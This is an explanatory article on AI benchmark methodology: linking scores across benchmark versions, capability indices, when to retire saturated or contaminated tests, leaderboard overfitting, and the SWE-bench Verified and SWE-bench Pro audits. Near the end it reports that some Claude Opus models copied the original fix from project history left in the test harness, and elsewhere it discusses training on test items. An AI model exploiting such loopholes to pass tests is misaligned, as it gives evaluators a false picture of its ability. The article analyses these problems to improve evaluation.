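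NIST found that on GPQA Diamond, the difficulty question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for models. An author who replaces one "expert" question with another therefore can't assume that the new version is equally hard.

Models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. One task involved reading small tables and the other judging logical arguments. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, so replacing a few questions would probably change its score more.

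### Linking whole benchmarks

Evaluators often publish only a model's average score, not its result on each item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each benchmark much like a single item. Their formula for the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^−α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. The models that took several benchmarks provide the links, so the researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer.

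The same approach can link two versions of one benchmark. The evaluator treats them as separate benchmarks and runs some models on both, which takes less work than rerunning every old model. These models should vary in ability, and their scores on both versions should be far from 0% and 100%.

Ho and colleagues set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time, and 95% of the estimates of this yearly improvement fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The overall trend therefore doesn't depend heavily on a few benchmarks.

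The uncertainty for individual models is harder to interpret, because the error bars show how far an estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse and are not confidence intervals. Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them.

A single number for capability also hides differences in skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence, so entering two versions of a test as separate benchmarks could give its subject too much weight.

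### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this formula in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. Its *Methodology* sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Epoch AI. The table shows the formula's predicted scores on two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4.

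| Index score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150, the level of GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| 174, the level of Claude Fable 5.2 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models better around 145 points but hardly separates them at 174. A model ten points above Claude Fable 5.2 would gain about 5 percentage points on WeirdML but only 0.2 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it gives a model an index score. It keeps the model's more extreme scores, but changes 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9% because its statistical method can't handle exact zeros and ones. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit affects the results. Taken alone, a perfect score on ARC-AGI would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty with the 99.9% limit,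 but 22 points above it with a 99% limit. The model's other scores reduce this effect.

The index's uncertainty can be large compared with the gaps between leading models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used an earlier method, gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that produces thousands of plausible sets of scores. Analysts can count how often one model scores higher than another across these sets, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

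Epoch AI now publishes 90% intervals that show each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no intervals because Epoch fixes their scores. Epoch explains that new data can change a model's score even if the model's own results stay the same, so anyone who quotes an index score should give the date.

The intervals don't account for the possibility that developers have trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch acknowledges that this could inflate some scores and cites some evidence that it is more common among open-weight models. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks whose scores developers publish with those whose scores they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that chance could explain. But the comparison left out benchmarks created before 2024, which have had the most time to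 leak.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how quickly AI prices fall after accounting for the models' rising capability. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models. Zhu estimated their difficulties and slopes first and kept them fixed when adding the other benchmarks, so any fault in the ten, such as contamination, would affect the whole capability scale.

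Six of the ten behaved differently for older and newer models in a way that contamination could explain. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it did change the distances between them. In two of Zhu's three calculations, the removal roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising capability. In the third, the change was smaller and could have been chance. Such a scale is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are.

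### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis intends its Progress Index to let readers compare models released years apart. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability across the company's own tests, based on item response theory.

Like Epoch's index, it summarises each model's capability as a single number. Its data should vary less in test set-up, because Artificial Analysis aims to test every model under the same conditions, while Epoch combines its own results with those of developers and outside leaderboards. But the short description leaves out how many models connect the older tests to the newer ones and how uncertain those links are, so readers should be cautious about small gaps between models from different years.

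The charts also show only the highest-scoring effort setting for each model. This gives a small advantage to models tested at many settings, for the same reason that the best of 27 equally good versions tends to score too high.

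## When should a benchmark be retired?

Even when the methods in the previous section make an old test's scores comparable with newer ones, the test may no longer be worth running. Suppose the five best models all score between 98% and 99% on the 500 bookkeeping questions. A customer choosing among them learns almost nothing from the scores, although the test would still identify a much weaker model.

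Whether a test is retired depends on what people use it for. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) defines retirement as no longer using a benchmark to evaluate current and future models. Researchers can still consult the old scores or study the test itself.

### Grounds for retirement

| Ground | How to measure it | Example from the bookkeeping test |
|---|---|---|
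| Saturation | Compare the gap between the top models with the sampling error | The top five are within 1 point |
| Contamination | Compare scores on the old items with scores on new, unseen items of the same kind | A model gets 95% on the old items and 80% on the new ones |
| Faulty items | Have experts recheck a random sample | 25 of the 500 answers are wrong |
| Overuse | Count how often developers have seen scores, then test on new items | A developer has tuned its model against the score 300 times |
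| Loss of relevance | Ask users whether the tasks still resemble their work | The questions assume paper invoices |

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven criteria, which cover every row except overuse and also include statistical bias. For example, if 99% of the cases in a fraud test are harmless, a model can score 99% by never reporting fraud. The researchers set no thresholds and expect the field to develop them through precedent, much as courts develop case law.

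Faulty questions can make a test useless before any model masters it. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU, the 57-subject knowledge test, which found errors in 6.49% of all questions and in 57% of the virology questions analysed. A perfect model that was marked wrong on every faulty question would score about 93.5%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models already score above 90%, so much of the remaining gap to 100% may be due to errors in the test.

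*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how far contamination can distort a ranking. The researchers deliberately trained versions of BART, a small language model from 2019, on public test items. One version scored 92.0% on MMLU, while the best model on the established leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. A model with little general ability can therefore score high on public items, though the experiment doesn't show how much real developers gain from contamination.

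A test can also lose relevance while its answer key stays correct. In the "needle in a haystack" test, a model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that many real applications require a model to find several facts and reason about them together.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They took the gap between the first and fifth models on each leaderboard and divided it by the uncertainty in that gap. If these models score *s*₁ and *s*₅ on a test of *n* items, the calculation is

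*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*)

saturation index = e^(−*R*²).

The index is close to 1 when the top models have similar scores and close to 0 when their scores differ widely. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. Dividing this gap of 0.01 by the uncertainty of 0.0338 gives an *R* of about 0.296 and an index of 0.916. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between first and fifth place was 11.4 points, and the index is 0.22.

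Akhtar and colleagues class a benchmark as highly saturated if its saturation index is 0.7 or more. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this standard, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This treats the 500 problems in MATH-500 as about 22. With all 500, the index would be 0.14, which the study classes as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the usual formula to the whole collection, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Their ranking changed much less (rank correlation 0.92), so the index is better for finding the most saturated tests than for counting how many are saturated.

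The index also doesn't show whether models have reached a test's ceiling. LiveBench, which is updated regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99, yet the top models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a better kind of model might still score higher. Retiring such a test could be premature.

The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) combines several measures, including how well a test separates models and how widely it is adopted. Tests with a reputation for being saturated average 0.225 on the index, and tests in active use average 0.605. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the second group, since they picked tests partly for their use in recent model reports and adoption is already part of the score.

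### Age, test size and secrecy

In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. In a regression that considered many properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. If MATH-500 had 5,000 problems and the models' scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. Writing more items is still a good idea.

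Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. Tests with open-ended questions had no clear advantage over multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

The most surprising result is that keeping test sets private seemed to give no protection against saturation. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) present this protection as a myth in slides for the paper. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Since 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, four benchmarks picked at random would include no highly saturated ones about 6% of the time. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been highly saturated, a simple comparison of the counts would not have met the usual 5% standard for significance. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with more private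 benchmarks.

The result also provides little evidence about contamination, which is the main reason for keeping a test private. Models can reach top scores on a private test by becoming good at the task.

### Wear from repeated use

Suppose the bookkeeping developer changes its model, checks the score and keeps the change only if the score rises. Some of each rise is luck on those particular 500 questions. After many rounds, the score becomes a worse measure of how the model would do on new questions, even if the developer has never seen the test questions.

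How much less depends on whether the developer chooses its models before or after seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard bound for models chosen beforehand. With *k* models and *n* items, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2*k* e^(−2ε²*n*).

For 500 items and 95% confidence, the possible error is 6.1 points for one model, 9.1 points for 100 models and 11.4 points for 10,000. These margins are wider than the confidence intervals in the first section because the bound is conservative and holds for any score. They grow slowly as models are added, because ε depends on *k* only through its logarithm.

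When the developer uses earlier scores to choose the next model, the error can grow much faster, in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits 500 random answer sheets and keeps those that score at least 50%. The attacker then answers each question with the most common answer among the sheets kept.

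The combined sheet would score about 71%, though the attacker would get 50% on new questions. The best single random sheet would score only about 57%, because each kept sheet is only slightly better than chance on these questions, while the vote adds up those small advantages.

An analyst can overfit to held-out data by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. They used half the examples for training and held out the other half. An analyst who picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves would report an accuracy of over 63% on the held-out half.

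### Revealing less of the score

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the same participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is 2 points and the bookkeeping developer's best score is 80%, the Ladder still reports 80% for a version that gets 81%. The developer can't tell whether the change helped slightly or did nothing, so it can't raise its score by collecting small gains that were due to luck.

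With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3),

so even a very large number of submissions does limited damage. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log *k* / *n*). They tried a version that sets its own margin on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a competition website. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, but little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this mainly shows that the method does no harm.

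Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A leaderboard that treated each of a developer's 27 private variants as a separate participant would lose much of the Ladder's protection.

Dwork and colleagues propose a different method, the reusable holdout. The developer has its own practice items, and the evaluator keeps a secret set. For each query, software compares the results on the two sets:

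1. If they differ by less than a threshold, 4 percentage points in the experiment, the software returns only the practice result.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the secret result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The method also adds random noise to the threshold, so the developer can't probe it to work out the secret result. In the simulation with random labels, this kept the analyst from overfitting to the secret set.

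The budget lets the evaluator retire a benchmark based on how much information developers have extracted from it, which is more sensible than using a fixed date. But the formal guarantee needs far more data than most AI benchmarks have. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million items for 100 queries, an error of at most 10 points and the smallest possible budget. They say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment.

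### New test images for ImageNet

These calculations describe the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked what had happened in practice with ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two sets of labelled pictures on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each, with 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

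Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new tests than older models did. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test to 1.7. This suggests that years of tuning had not worn out the old tests. If it had, newer models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from.

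Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were harder. Both the original ImageNet team and Recht's team paid online workers to confirm what each picture showed. When Recht and colleagues used only the pictures that workers had confirmed most often, average accuracy went from 11.8 points below the original test to 2.1 points above it. They can't rule out that overuse had raised every model's score by about the same amount without changing their ranking.

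*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses similar evidence, including a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, and concludes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful longer than worst-case theory suggests. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers are in effect using the Ladder if they look only at whether a new model clearly beats the previous best.

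### What carries over to language models

The error bounds still apply to a private language test if the developer learns nothing but the score, but not to a public test, because the developer can train directly on the questions and answers. Even a developer that doesn't train on them can read each failed reply and learn much more than it would from a single percentage. Language benchmarks also tend to be smaller, and √(*k*/*n*) is about 4.5 times as large at 500 items as at 10,000.

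The ImageNet result is therefore less reassuring for language models. The image models learned from a fixed set of training pictures, while a language model's training data may include the test. The ranking of image models held through ten years of tuning on ImageNet, but the BART experiment shows that a ranking wouldn't hold if some developers trained on the test items and others didn't.

Recht's method generalizes better than the result, because a benchmark's author can always write new items in the same way as the originals and see whether scores fall. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. They collected 19 new tasks, mostly from fields that the original test didn't cover, and ran 12 agent configurations on these and on a corrected version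 of the original. The average score was 94.0% on the corrected test and 90.8% on the new tasks. The difference is equivalent to less than one of the 19 new tasks, so it shows no sign of serious wear, but 19 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate amount.

### A process for retirement

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that whoever retires a test should assess it against the criteria, then publish a report with the reasons, then notify its users. Retirement can be full or partial. Partial retirement suits a test with some leaked, mislabelled or unbalanced items, because the author can remove or correct those and release a new version. If the task itself no longer matters, the whole test usually has to be retired.

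The report identifies the affected version and gives the evidence, the timetable, a replacement and advice on interpreting old scores. The sample report describes a fictional retirement of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the software-repair tasks described earlier, based on real faults in the test. The problem description contained the exact solution in 4.3% of tasks, left out essential information in 10.0% and included a misleading solution in 5.0%. The sample report gives users three months' notice and directs them to a filtered version of the test.

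Retirement notices should appear wherever the test was published, much like retraction notices for scientific papers. Public bodies and industry groups could also keep lists of retired tests and the reasons for retiring them. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a named contact, receive an answer by a set date and propose partial retirement instead. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend including independent experts on a review board.

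They suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep such a list for tests of dangerous capabilities, for example in biology. Developers selling models in the EU would then have to update their documentation by a deadline. Outdated tests matter more for these capabilities than on a commercial leaderboard, because an inadequate test could make a dangerous model look safe. Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of approved benchmarks are especially vulnerable, since regulators often can't update them as quickly as the tests become outdated.

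San Joaquin and colleagues go too far in suggesting that authorities could speed up retirement by blocking access to models that developers had tested on retired benchmarks. A developer that published an old score beside a new one would then be worse off than one that published only the new score. It would be enough for authorities to reject the old score as evidence of safety.

### Who decides, and who resists

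Nobody has general authority to retire a public benchmark. The author knows the test best and can stop maintaining it, but can't stop others from running it. Some authors abandon their tests without notice, and outsiders may notice sooner that a task no longer resembles real work. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let public bodies retire a test if its author doesn't reply or, in an emergency, before contacting the author.

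Developers and leaderboard operators usually decide separately when to stop using a benchmark. OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, but many tests disappear from model reports without announcement. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* found that the developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500. Readers can't tell whether a developer left out a test because it was saturated, it was expensive to run or the result was disappointing.

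A leaderboard can also retire a test gradually. The scoring method in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) automatically reduces a test's weight as it stops separating the best models, until it contributes almost nothing. This avoids arguments about a retirement date but deals only with saturation, so a contaminated test that still separates models would keep its weight.

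Developers have reason to resist retiring a test because, as San Joaquin and colleagues point out, a new one breaks the continuity of a leaderboard and can undermine earlier claims to have the best model. A test's authors may also want to protect their reputations and the software they have built around it. However, a developer that is losing on a test gains from its retirement.

Authors could prevent some of these disputes by publishing the retirement rule with the test, before anyone knows which developer it will favour. San Joaquin's and Akhtar's teams both recommend planning for retirement at the design stage. The accountants could commit to stop ranking models once the top five were statistically indistinguishable for two quarters in a row, and to replace any question that two independent reviewers found faulty. Anyone could still use the test for other purposes after the ranking was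 retired.

### Uses for a saturated test

Nadgir and colleagues argue that people often retire a test just when it becomes most informative about things other than accuracy. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others tied at 97.4%. Among the tied agents, GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run than GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting.

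The saturated test was also useful for studying reliability. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A user who relied on these ratings to decide which answers to check would waste a lot of time checking correct ones.

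The choice of scaffold also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but its results differed between them on 12 of the 39 tasks. The test was saturated only for the best combinations of model and scaffold, so it could still help a developer choose between scaffolds.

Saturation even helped Nadgir and colleagues improve the test. By reading the logs of capable agents, they found 15 errors in the original 45 tasks, as well as 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as copying a result from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. The top scores were still near 100% after the corrections, and the corrected scores are better evidence of real ability than the original ones.

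They also measured whether agents save people time, using 20 published papers that were not part of the benchmark. Five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce a result, 25 with an agent and 25 alone. Working alone took 2.11 times as long on average, and the true difference was probably larger because five of the solo attempts reached the three-hour limit. This is useful evidence about agents, but it is a better reason to run a new study than to keep the old test.

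Old tests can also catch regressions, which are losses of abilities a model used to have. A test near its ceiling is good for this because scores near the ceiling vary little by chance. On 500 questions, a fall from 99% to 97% is unlikely to be chance, whereas a fall from 80% to 78% could easily be. A company that updates its bookkeeping model every month could keep running a saturated test for this reason alone.

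These uses depend on the test still being valid. If a model has memorised the answers, it may also solve the tasks more cheaply and consistently than it would solve new ones. Contamination is therefore a stronger reason than saturation to stop using a test altogether.

### What should replace classic reasoning tests

Authors who do replace a saturated test often write a harder one in the same format. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published in May, argues that this no longer works for reasoning. The classic test used only text, had answers that were easy to grade, and set problems that human experts could solve within several hours. The science test GPQA lasted longer than most but is now clearly saturated. Epoch recommends giving up at least one of these features:

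| Feature to give up | Kind of test Epoch suggests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Questions about images and space | AI is improving quickly here too |
| Short tasks | Long runs of card games, or building a complete compiler | Each attempt takes longer and costs more |
| Easy grading | Articles, legal scholarship or mathematics judged by professionals | Experts need time to judge the work |
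| Problems experts can solve | Unsolved mathematics, or making software run faster | Suitable problems are hard to find |

Epoch's staff tried the first option by laying out and labelling the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture. They gave AI models the instructions and asked at which step each part was first needed. In spring 2026, the best models got about 40% right. Epoch's informal trials suggested that a person could do the task in well under half an hour. One person can make such a test in a week, so this option takes the least work of the four.

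For work that is hard to grade, Epoch suggests using competitions and journals that already judge people's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. This gives authors an established standard, but experts' time is limited, as the First Proof organisers found.

Computers can grade some tasks that are beyond human ability, for example by timing a faster program or checking certain mathematical solutions. Optimisation tasks may stay useful longest, because they often have no perfect score. An unsolved mathematics problem is useful as a test only until someone publishes a solution, and AI has been solving such problems quickly since Epoch made its suggestion.

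## What happened when SWE-bench Verified was retired?

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of how well AI models write software. OpenAI, which had helped create this set of 500 tasks, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

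The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Its tasks are based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In each task, the model gets one report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the problem. The benchmark's software then runs two sets of tests written by the project's own programmers. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its code has to pass all of them.

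These tests came with the fix that the project accepted, so some of them check details that only the people who made that fix could know. In one task, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a setting called "copy". The test passes only if the new code displays a warning with the exact wording that the programmers agreed on in a discussion the model has no access to.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description left out too much, and again on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% of the tasks were removed. From those left, OpenAI kept as many as it could that would take an engineer more than an hour, chose the rest at random, and released the final 500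 in August 2024 with all the developers' ratings.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the tasks.

### The audit of 138 tasks

Developers put SWE-bench Verified scores in their launch announcements, and companies used them to choose products. Progress slowed in the six months before February 2026, when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

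OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Result of the review | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
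| Tests too narrow | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All faulty tasks | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

A test is too narrow if it accepts only one way of solving the problem. In one task, the model has to change pylint, a tool for checking Python code, so that its diagrams show the type of each variable. The original fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests load that function by name. That name isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

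A test is too wide if it checks for work that isn't in the task description. One example is a task from sympy, a mathematics library. It involves a function that finds the roots of equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after a division counts. The only problem in the description is that the function misses the root zero in certain cases. The original repair fixed this and two other problems, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but not the other two.

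The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 struggled with them. Models are more likely to fail a faulty task, so the error rate of the whole benchmark is probably lower. It would be 16.4% if the other 362 tasks were all sound, but some probably aren't. A task that o3 solved every time could still have tests that accept bad solutions, or narrow tests that o3 passed because it had seen the original fix. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

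### What the models had seen before

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task from Django, software for building websites, require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

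OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 knew the description, the tests and the original repair, and had 15 turns to get the same information out of each model. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 saw a fragment of one description and gave the exact condition that the repair had added to the code.
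- Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word and named the file and function that contained it.
- Gemini received only a task's identifier and produced the repair, including the line numbers.

GPT-5 could have revealed the answers while asking its questions. OpenAI used another model to check for this, and its staff read the examples it published. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. The evidence therefore shows that models from all three developers were contaminated, but not how much this raised their scores.

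### How faulty tests reward memory

On its own, a test that rejects valid solutions lowers every model's score. But a model that has memorized the original pylint fix will name its function "get_annotation" and pass, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen the fix will probably fail. On tasks like this, the benchmark partly measures what was in the training data.

Suppose model A solves 390 of the 418 tasks in which the audit found no fault, and none of the 82 faulty ones. Model B solves 369 of the 418 and passes 31 of the faulty ones because it memorized the answers. A scores 78.0% and B scores 80.0%, so the model that is worse at programming ranks first. Those 31 tasks add 6.2 percentage points to B's score, slightly more than the best score's rise in the six months before the audit.

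Later scores also suggest that models can pass many of the faulty tasks. The leading model on Vals AI's leaderboard in September 2026 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks. If the tests hadn't changed, it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the fixes, or been better than earlier models at guessing what a project's programmers would do. OpenAI's engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

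### Who stopped reporting the benchmark

OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Vals AI later stopped testing new models on SWE-bench Verified.

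Anthropic continued to report scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April, scored 87.6%, up from 80.8% for its predecessor. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in this benchmark and two related ones (quoted in Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The SWE-bench website also kept its leaderboard open.

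Anthropic also reported a SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 the same month, it noted alongside its own SWE-bench Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation.

### The design of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing services to AI developers, built SWE-bench Pro to be harder than SWE-bench Verified and less exposed to contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of start-ups, and Scale holds back 858. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Scale expected this to discourage AI developers from training on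 them.

The best models initially scored about 23% on the new test's public tasks, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on the old test and 45.9% on the new one, and concludes that half of its apparent skill was leakage. The comparison can't show this, because the new tasks were also meant to be harder.

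Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* still took its tasks and tests from changes that programmers had made to real projects, which had caused trouble before, although Scale's staff checked the tests and added a list of requirements to each task description. In February, the benchmark's code repository recorded the removal of several out-of-date tests, including some that worked only if the year was 2025.

### Four audits of SWE-bench Pro

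Criticism began the day after OpenAI's recommendation, with a post on the forum LessWrong called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Its author checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that many tests were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. Another test wrongly requires an "is not one of" check to return false when comparing the number 3 with the list 5, 3.14159, 4.

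| Audit | What it examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post, February | 100 random tasks | Lenient tests were the most common fault |
| Comment on that post | The whole set | 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable |
| Datacurve, May | 30 random tasks, with 30 runs of each | 24% wrongly failed and 8.5% wrongly passed |
| OpenAI, July | 731 public tasks, with close review of 286 | About 30% of tasks broken |

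Datacurve, a start-up, published its audit together with a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of thirty tasks and had a language model judge whether the solutions worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the official grading was wrong in about a third of the runs. The sample is small, and the judge can make mistakes too.

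Datacurve also found that some models had copied the answer. The harness left each project's full history, including the original repair, on the computer the agent used. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 looked up the repair in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, which accounted for about 18% and 25% of their passes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

If 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's published passes had also come from copying, and it could not have solved those tasks without copying, its score would fall from 64.3% to about 53%, below GPT-5.4's. Datacurve's audit does not show that Anthropic's own tests had the same loophole, which is easy to close. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all project history after the date of the problem report.

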